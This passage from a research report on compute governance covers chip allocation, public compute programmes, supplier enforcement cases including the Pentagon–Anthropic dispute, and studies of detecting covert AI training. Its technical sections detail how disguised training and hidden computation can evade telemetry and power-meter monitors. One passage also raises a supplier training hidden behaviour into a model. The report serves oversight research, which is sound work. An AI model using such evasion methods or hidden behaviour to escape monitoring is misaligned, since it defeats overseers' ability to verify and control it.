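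There is better evidence that suppliers put their own AI projects ahead of paying customers. In January 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if Microsoft had given cloud customers all the chips it had brought online in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had used some of those chips for its Copilot products and research teams. The difference in growth was small, but Microsoft knowingly gave up cloud revenue to develop its own AI.

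### Nvidia's quota for Chinese customers

A chip maker can also try to influence whom its customers serve. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, says the newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter. The quota applies only to new contracts. It covers providers worldwide, not just those in Asia, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026).

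Nvidia's sales and regional teams reportedly passed on the instruction orally. When the news agency AFP asked about it, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, and said that American policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. The evidence for the quota therefore comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, although there were five of them and Nvidia did not deny the story.

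The rule is unwritten, and reports differ on what it limits. The Financial Times wrote of "services", while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a revenue threshold. If Chinese customers pay more per chip than others, a limit of 49% of revenue gives them less than 49% of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators must now track their Chinese share, but nobody has published a definition of a Chinese company.

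The quota also makes Chinese developers' access depend on demand from everyone else. A provider that rents 3,000 chips to non-Chinese customers can rent no more than about 2,880 to Chinese ones, even if thousands more are idle.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access took effect sixteen days after the report. The two restrictions have a similar purpose but work quite differently.

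| | Nvidia's reported quota | BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Spoken instruction | Published regulation, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Limit on Chinese customers | 49% of a provider's services | About 760 H100s per data centre, unless BIS grants a licence |
| Chips covered | Nvidia's | Advanced chips from any maker, if American export rules apply to them |
| Existing arrangements | Unaffected | Operators above the limit need a licence within 90 days |
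| Penalty | Not reported, but presumably fewer chips from Nvidia | Future export restrictions, and potentially penalties for breaking export law |

The quota grows with the provider's size, while the legal threshold is fixed. If Nvidia measures services by number of chips, the quota would let a provider with 20,000 H100s in one data centre rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, about 13 times the legal threshold. The quota would be the stricter limit only for a provider with fewer than about 1,550 H100s or a BIS licence. For most large data centres, Nvidia's policy may therefore have mattered for only a few weeks.

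Nvidia can change its allocation policy quickly and informally, and a cloud provider that objects has no obvious court or regulator to turn to. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips, so few providers could do without Nvidia as a supplier.

Nvidia had already used this power in July 2026, when it reportedly removed more than half of its Asian customers from its list of approved buyers. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* notes that an operator that has done nothing wrong could lose its place because of a shareholder it can't easily explain, and then have to reapply under criteria Nvidia hasn't published. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, Nvidia's staff now visit customers' data centres and verify their contracts.

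Nvidia tightened these checks under pressure from the US government. Private terms are therefore harder to separate from public ones, because a government that can persuade a dominant supplier may not need to write a rule, invite comments on it or defend it in court. Neither the quota nor the BIS rule includes a safety test.

### Public compute

Governments also allocate compute, and they can set almost any terms. A public programme loses no revenue when an applicant withdraws, so it could require safety testing much more easily than a cloud company could. Whether public programmes require such testing is a useful test of how much allocators care about safety when they are free to ask for it.

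The last column of the table shows how long each of the five programmes, doing nothing else, would need to match the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. Outside estimates put that training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The calculation assumes every chip is an H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

| Programme | Size | Who qualifies | Safety, ethics or reporting terms | Time to match Grok 4 |
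|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | About 3.8 exaflops at its launch in 2024, or a few thousand H100s | Researchers and educators in the US, and some small companies with federal grants | First call sought research on safe and trustworthy AI; projects report their results | About 10 years |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, its largest machine at launch | Researchers and small companies in the UK | Research funders ask applicants about ethics and responsible innovation | About 7 years |
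| EU AI factories | 19 selected by late 2025; the JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 chips | Researchers, startups and other companies in the EU and associated countries | Calls for projects favour ethical AI; users report their results | About 20 months on JUPITER |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 chips by late 2025, spread over several providers | Indian startups, researchers, students and public bodies, at subsidised prices | A separate part of the mission funds safety research | About 13 months, if the chips formed one cluster |
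| California's CalCompute | No chips yet | Not yet settled | The law calls for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" | Not applicable |

The people who run these programmes act on their concern for safety mostly through the projects they choose. The first NAIRR call invited work on testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, priority access to its new machines. Both decisions give safety researchers more compute, but neither they nor the ethics questions on application forms require developers to test a finished model before releasing it.

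Government compute awards may lack strict conditions partly because the awards are small. A university group with a few hundred chips is unlikely to train a dangerous frontier model, and a demanding safety audit could cost more than its whole project. The lack of strict conditions is therefore weak evidence that governments wouldn't impose them on larger projects.

India has made some of the largest awards. In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission promised the startup Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. Using all of them at the efficiency assumed in the table, Sarvam could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 5% of the estimate for Grok 4 but more than the 10^25 above which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a safety condition on an award this large would not seem excessive.

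The award to Sarvam is also a case of a public body using compute to influence whose values AI reflects. The Indian government wanted models that work well in the country's languages and draw on Indian data, so it chose developers that would build them and didn't need to write rules about how a model should answer particular questions.

Public allocators partly depend on private suppliers. For the NAIRR pilot, Nvidia contributed $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits. It would be awkward for a programme that relies on donations to set safety conditions that its donors' own models don't meet.

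Europe's planned gigafactories will be a better test. Each is supposed to have around 100,000 advanced chips. If these were H100s, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months, and faster chips would take less time. Companies will own much of this capacity alongside governments and will want paying customers, so public officials may have less freedom to set conditions than in the smaller programmes. CalCompute's terms are also undecided. SB 53 created a group to plan it and report by 1 January 2027, but the project also needs money from the state budget.

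### OpenAI's pledge of 20% for alignment

Once a developer has compute, its managers decide how much goes to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over the next four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was supposed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. OpenAI had not published a schedule or figures that outsiders could use to check its progress.

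Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the compute it set aside would have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or just over 1% of what OpenAI was using two years later. The true share could be somewhat higher, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

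## Cases where access was cut off, threatened or made conditional

No outsider could enforce OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research, but a supplier can enforce an access term by switching off the customer's service, and a government can try to make other companies stop dealing with the customer. Amazon and Microsoft have each cut off services to a prominent cloud customer for breaking their rules, though neither customer was an AI developer. In 2026 the American government twice put pressure on Anthropic, which is an AI developer. Chip-smuggling prosecutions are also a form of enforcement, but they punish people for how they obtained chips, not for how they trained a model.

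### Amazon and Parler

In January 2021 AWS hosted Parler, a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and claimed 15 million accounts. Parler preferred to remove as few posts as possible, but its contract made it responsible for keeping users' posts within AWS's acceptable-use policy, which was broader then than it is now. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the policy banned content that was "defamatory, obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable".

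AWS said it had complained to Parler for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. It cut off service only after supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January. On 9 January it told Parler by email that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, and blamed it on the rush of new users after Twitter banned Trump.

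Parler went offline and sued. It argued that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach and had cut it off to help Twitter. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service while the case continued. One clause of the contract allowed 30 days, but the next let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately if the customer had broken the agreement, and Parler didn't deny that it had. The First Amendment didn't help Parler either, because it restrains governments, not private companies.

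*Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that on the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones web presence that relied on a Russian-owned service. Parler replaced its cloud provider with a small hosting company, SkySilk, and returned properly in mid-February after about five weeks. The clearest change in its moderation came from Apple, which it couldn't replace as the way to reach iPhone users. Apple had removed Parler from its App Store and let it back that spring only after Parler agreed to moderate more strictly. The iPhone version then hid posts that Parler's software classed as hate speech, but people could still read them on its website.

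AWS has since given itself less discretion. The policy it adopted in July 2021, six months after it suspended Parler, no longer bans "objectionable" content. AWS could probably still suspend Parler under the new policy's ban on encouraging violence, but it would have a harder time dropping an AI developer just because it found a model's answers offensive.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

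On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

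Microsoft had come under pressure well before August. The Associated Press had published an investigation in February, and employees had protested. By The New Arab's count, a dozen of them were fired or arrested. Still, Microsoft made its decision 50 days after the Guardian's article, whereas AWS suspended Parler four days after the Capitol attack.

Microsoft investigated by checking its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, because it had promised customers not to look at their data. These records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access under its privacy commitments. Without those sources, Microsoft might have seen a large storage bill and nothing to suggest that the customer was breaking its terms.

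Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands before the decision, within days of the first article, according to a later Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the calls to AWS, which, if true, means the surveillance continued with a different supplier. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

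Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked it to suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses. The digital rights group EFF had raised similar concerns with Google and Amazon, but neither gave a substantive answer.

In the bargaining model, a supplier has power over a customer that would find it hard to leave. Leaving was hard for Parler and apparently easy for Unit 8200. But both providers already had the rule they eventually enforced, and both had received complaints or bad publicity before the event that made them act. A safety condition in a cloud contract might likewise go unenforced until a scandal. This would be a serious weakness in a rule about how developers train models, because the scandal would probably come after the model was in use.

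### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a condition Anthropic had set on the Pentagon's use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, based partly on emails from both sides.

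In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put the same clause into every AI services contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

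Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced online that no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He formalized the designation on 3 March.

#### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses can veto their decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that commanders who needed an exception could call the company in real time. He also wrote that an AI model was a black box, so a supplier that disapproved of military operations might train hidden behaviour into it that the Pentagon might not notice until the model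 failed in combat. As evidence of such disapproval, he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Anthropic also said that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once it was on military systems. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

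The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make military decisions. But it could have protected its authority over those decisions by buying from another company, which Hegseth said it could do, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. The harder question was whether the government could also stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

#### Whether the ban reached the cloud suppliers

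The Pentagon is a customer of the companies that supply Anthropic with compute, though it supplies none itself. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Nvidia does business with the military and sells Anthropic chips that are vital to its survival. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) added that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic while supplying the military. The ban, as Hegseth worded it, covered all three. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the ban "attempted corporate murder", according to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026).

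None of the three big cloud companies announced that it would comply. Within a week of the ban, Microsoft's lawyers had decided that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, according to Fortune (2026). *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports similar statements from Google and Amazon. These statements were mostly about selling Claude to the companies' own customers, through services such as Amazon's Bedrock, and did not directly address the chips that Anthropic rents. However, Google said it could work with Anthropic on any "non-defense related projects", which is broad enough to include renting it chips.

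Microsoft (2026) also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. Microsoft said that without the order it would have to "act immediately to alter existing product and contract configurations" with the Pentagon, because some of the products it sold there used Claude (quoted in MLex, *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation*, 2026).

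The government made concessions once it had to defend the ban in court. One, listed in the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, was that military contractors could use Claude for other work. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban and the related orders with a preliminary injunction, so the ban stood for just under four weeks.

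Anthropic's later deals suggest that it kept its supply of compute. Amazon increased its investment in Anthropic in April, and SpaceX, a large military contractor, leased it Colossus 1 in May. The injunction protected both companies when they made these deals, so the deals don't show what they would have done if the ban had stayed in force. Lin noted in August that Hegseth had never withdrawn his order and that the Pentagon could enforce it by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it.

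The threat did affect Anthropic's customers. Over a hundred businesses contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that several defence contractors had begun moving to other AI providers even though many analysts doubted that the ban was legal. Contractors probably moved first because they could replace Claude fairly easily, while Amazon or Google would have had to give up a huge customer and perhaps sell a valuable stake.

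#### The August and September rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had made it under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 law on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What creates a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | Any person who may sabotage or "manipulate" a system |
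| Is hostile intent necessary? | In effect, yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on all but one of its main claims | Designation upheld |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Nearly all the official reasoning was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had also behaved as if it didn't believe its own account of the risk. Days before calling Claude a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security, and the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By August the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor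 access to Claude. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but struck down the wider measures.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good reasons or bad. In their view the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. On this reading, an openly stated restriction can count as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

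Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that Katsas and Rao had stretched it to cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

If Henderson is right about the effect of the ruling, a cloud company that sells to the Pentagon could also be designated a supply-chain risk for enforcing its own use policy, as Microsoft did against the Israeli unit. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court and represents companies including Amazon and Google, warns that the decision undermines suppliers' freedom to set contract terms. Cloud companies that want military business now have a reason to leave safety conditions out of their contracts.

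The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, and its contractors can use Claude only for work outside those contracts.

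#### What changed

Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, saying that doing so would erode the purpose for which it was founded. This made the condition unusually hard for it to accept. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

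The Pentagon got what it wanted by switching developers. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with AI. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The bargaining model predicts such a switch when a powerful buyer wants a developer to give up something the developer values highly. Replacing the developer is easier than persuading it, and the new developer's alignment preferences then shape everything else the model does.

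### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three months after the supply-chain designation, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Anthropic complied and worked with officials on their concerns. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce removed the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review. Users began to get the models back the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The models' return alone doesn't show whether Anthropic changed them or persuaded officials that they were already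 safe enough.

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts but gave way to Commerce. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon two of its principles permanently, while Commerce wanted only to examine two products. Export law also carries heavy penalties and gives companies few ways to challenge a decision, so a lawsuit against Commerce might have taken longer than the review.

The legal basis for the June order deserves more scrutiny than it could get in an 18-day dispute. IAPS thinks the House version of the Remote Access Security Act could give Commerce clear authority over foreign access to American models, but the Senate had not passed it as of June.

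#### Control of a model and control of compute

Commerce did not take away any of Anthropic's chips. Anthropic could presumably keep training its next model and running its older ones, and it still owed its suppliers for the capacity. If a supplier had withdrawn the chips, it would have affected a different part of the business.

| | Ordering a developer to withdraw a model | Cutting off its compute |
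|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The developer | One or more suppliers |
| What stops | Use of that model | Training and use of any model on those chips |
| When it can work | After training | Before, during or after training |
| What the authority can examine | The model's actual behaviour | Mainly who the customer is and how much it uses |
| How the developer can respond | Change the model, or offer an older one | Find other chips |
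| Effect on weights people have already downloaded | Almost none | Almost none, but it can prevent training in the first place |

Withdrawing a model allows more precise influence over how AI behaves than withdrawing compute. Officials can test the model, object to particular answers or abilities, and keep it off the market until the developer fixes them. Someone who controls only compute has to either guess before training what the model will be like or take away chips that also serve models nobody has complained about.

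Controlling compute works better than giving orders to a developer when the government has no authority over the developer, or when the developer plans to publish its weights. The US Commerce Department could give orders to Anthropic, an American company that did not publish the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not have forced the Chinese developer Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, but it could try to limit the chips Moonshot uses.

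A government with power over models released in its own country needs compute suppliers less than the theory suggests. The June order required nothing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, and contractual protections like those OpenAI negotiated with CoreWeave would not have prevented it.

### Refusing a developer over unsafe training

The theoretical case for compute governance depends heavily on a supplier learning that a developer is training a frontier model unsafely and refusing to serve it. None of these disputes involved that situation. Parler was a social network, Microsoft's customer was a military unit, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a developer's model. Commerce acted after the training was finished.

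Musk claimed that SpaceX could reclaim Anthropic's compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but SpaceX later expanded the deal. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a provider refusing or suspending a frontier developer over safety, and they don't show whether that has ever happened. It would probably be rare, because the published cloud terms and contracts don't cover how safely customers train their models.

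Figures on suspensions could help answer the question if they were separated by reason and by the customer's size, and if they included warnings that led a customer to change its plans. A total for all customers would be of little use, because a large cloud company has a great many small accounts and perhaps a few dozen customers that could train a large model. If it suspended 50,000 accounts in a year for spam, stolen credit cards and hacking, and one for unsafe AI training, the important case would be 0.002% of the total.

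### Quiet refusals and quiet compliance

Disputes become public when someone refuses to back down or a journalist finds out, which skews the evidence. In the bargaining model, a customer gives in when complying hurts it less than leaving or cheating would, so the disputes that last long enough to attract attention tend to involve demands that the customer finds very hard to accept. For example, Parler had built its brand on light moderation, and Anthropic considered its two restrictions part of its reason to exist.

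Suppose suppliers privately make 100 demands of AI developers. Eighty are for something minor, such as a security audit, and the developers agree. Twenty are for something the developers consider essential. Developers give in to ten of these and publicly refuse the other ten. Ninety demands have succeeded, but newspapers report only the ten refusals, so a reader might conclude that suppliers have no influence. A few public refusals are therefore weak evidence of how often threats work.

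Failures to enforce are also hard to see, because a provider that ignores a breach has no reason to announce it. If journalists had not found sources who knew about Unit 8200's storage, outsiders would not have known that Microsoft was failing to enforce one of its rules. The publicly known cases could therefore make providers look both more vigilant and less influential than they are.

Refusing a new customer is easier to hide than suspending an existing one, especially when chips are scarce. A provider that distrusts a startup's approach to safety, or dislikes its politics, can say it has no capacity left. The startup has no contract to enforce and no way to check whether the claim is true. Lin described how the Pentagon could similarly punish a contractor for dealing with Anthropic by passing it over for later contracts.

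Lawsuits are one of the few ways to learn about private pressure. The public can read parts of Amodei's emails with Michael, including the one written a day after the designation, because Anthropic sued and the emails became part of the court file. If a developer had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, its contract would have been slightly different and there would probably be no public record of the threat.

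## Technical studies of what a provider can see and enforce

Microsoft learned from journalists what Unit 8200 was storing, because it had promised not to look at its customers' data. A cloud provider trying to enforce a safety condition on an AI developer would have a similar problem. It can measure its chips' activity in great detail, but most safety conditions concern things that leave little trace on a chip, such as whether anyone tested the model.

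### Who the customer is

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that the providers already collect customers' names, government identity documents, bank details, tax identifiers, and login locations and devices. Customers can fake much of this information, but they would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing record of which chips they rented and for how long. Providers can therefore be more certain of how much computing they sold than of who bought it.

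A provider can afford what banks call enhanced due diligence on the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. This may include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Doing the same for every customer near the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s would be expensive.

There don't appear to be any published error rates for identity checks on compute customers. They would be hard to measure because a provider fooled by a shell company usually doesn't know it.

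### How much compute it uses

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating a customer's total computation. In the simplest version, the provider uses only the bill. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time to get the maximum computation the customer could have done, then multiplies that by an assumed utilisation to get a realistic figure.

If a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips could perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations at their peak 16-bit speed, or about 3.1 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The provider can be fairly confident that a single training run using all this compute would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. It can't be sure the run would stay below 10^26, because 8-bit arithmetic would double the maximum to 1.5 × 10^26.

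More direct measurements can narrow the range. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can also measure memory traffic, traffic between machines, and power use. But the provider can't tell from a total how the customer divided the compute. The customer could have used the same rental to train one large model or ten small ones, or to answer users' questions for three months.

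Some developers run their own data centres, as Google and SpaceX do, so there is no separate provider to consult. An outside inspector might not trust the operator's own records and could install a power meter instead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss. Their starting point is that the total energy *E* has three parts:

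*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

Here *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the energy per operation for each, and *E*₀ the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The inspector sees only *E*. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work could use anywhere from 100 to 140 megawatt-hours, a reading of 140 might mean that the operator did the declared work inefficiently, or did it efficiently and used the other 40 megawatt-hours for hidden work.

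Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector reading the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. This bound is deliberately cautious, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When they let the inspector rerun the declared work and imposed every other restriction they considered, the bound fell to 0.059. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to count operations, though it is much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing.

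### Whether it is training or running a model

Workload classification means sorting a customer's computing jobs into categories. Heim and colleagues first separate AI from other uses of the same chips, such as graphics and scientific computing. They then divide AI work into design (small experiments), training, enhancement (further training of a finished model) and deployment.

The crudest classifier uses only the size of the order, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of tightly connected chips is probably going to train a model. A better one uses operating data, because in a large training run the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little traffic to or from the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such data to improve their services.

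They suggest that a provider collect examples of known jobs on each type of large cluster it offers and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. The provider would then ask each large customer what it planned to run, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and investigate if the two didn't match or the result was uncertain.

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best evidence that this might work came from cooperative users. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from MIT could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, and that accuracy would fall if customers disguised their work.

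#### Experiments with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested both problems in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at a time, and in 421 of those runs they tried to disguise training as something else. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them.

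A cloud provider could use this method on its tenants because it controls the machines. An operator inspecting itself could falsify the readings, so other researchers have tried instruments that an inspector would own. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 ordinary five-second traces and 680 disguised ones, using 17 open-weight models.

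Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200. Kimpson recorded only permitted work and had the detector flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. With this method, an inspector wouldn't have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power data to test whether a meter at the edge of a data centre could detect the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run.

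| Study | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of all samples classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of ordinary traces classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second samples of training flagged | All 188 scored episodes of hidden training detected |
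| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | As little as 27% of five-minute samples, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures come from disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The training they disguised also ran on single chips. When disguised training was spread over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging, because frontier training uses thousands of chips that have to communicate. But none of these experiments used real data from a cluster close to that size.

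Disguises also make training less efficient. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, the most effective disguise didn't slow the chips, but small-scale tests suggested that the developer would need 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. A developer paying billions of dollars for compute might find it cheaper to comply with most safety conditions than to disguise its training.

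Kimpson's method has a different weakness. It depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising any false alarms that might reveal the problem.

#### False alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training but also mistook 3.06% of other work for training. If 1,000 customers claimed only to run finished models and ten of them were secretly training, a single check of each customer would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 innocent ones. Three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A provider could reasonably ask all 40 flagged customers for an explanation, but it would be wrong to cut them all off automatically.

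False alarms add up when a provider monitors many chips continuously. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored independently would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The provider could choose to respond only when the detector flags many chips at once. That would suit frontier training, but researchers would need to test it on a large cluster.

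#### Training that looks like use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference could become harder to separate. Reinforcement learning, for example, is a form of training that uses inference to generate a model's attempts at a task. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the chips that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

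During the reinforcement learning of Reflection's Beam, a classifier that examined chips one at a time might have labelled many of them as only running a model. To recognise the whole job as training, the provider would have to notice that these chips were sending their results to other chips that were updating the model's parameters.

### What confidentiality and encryption hide

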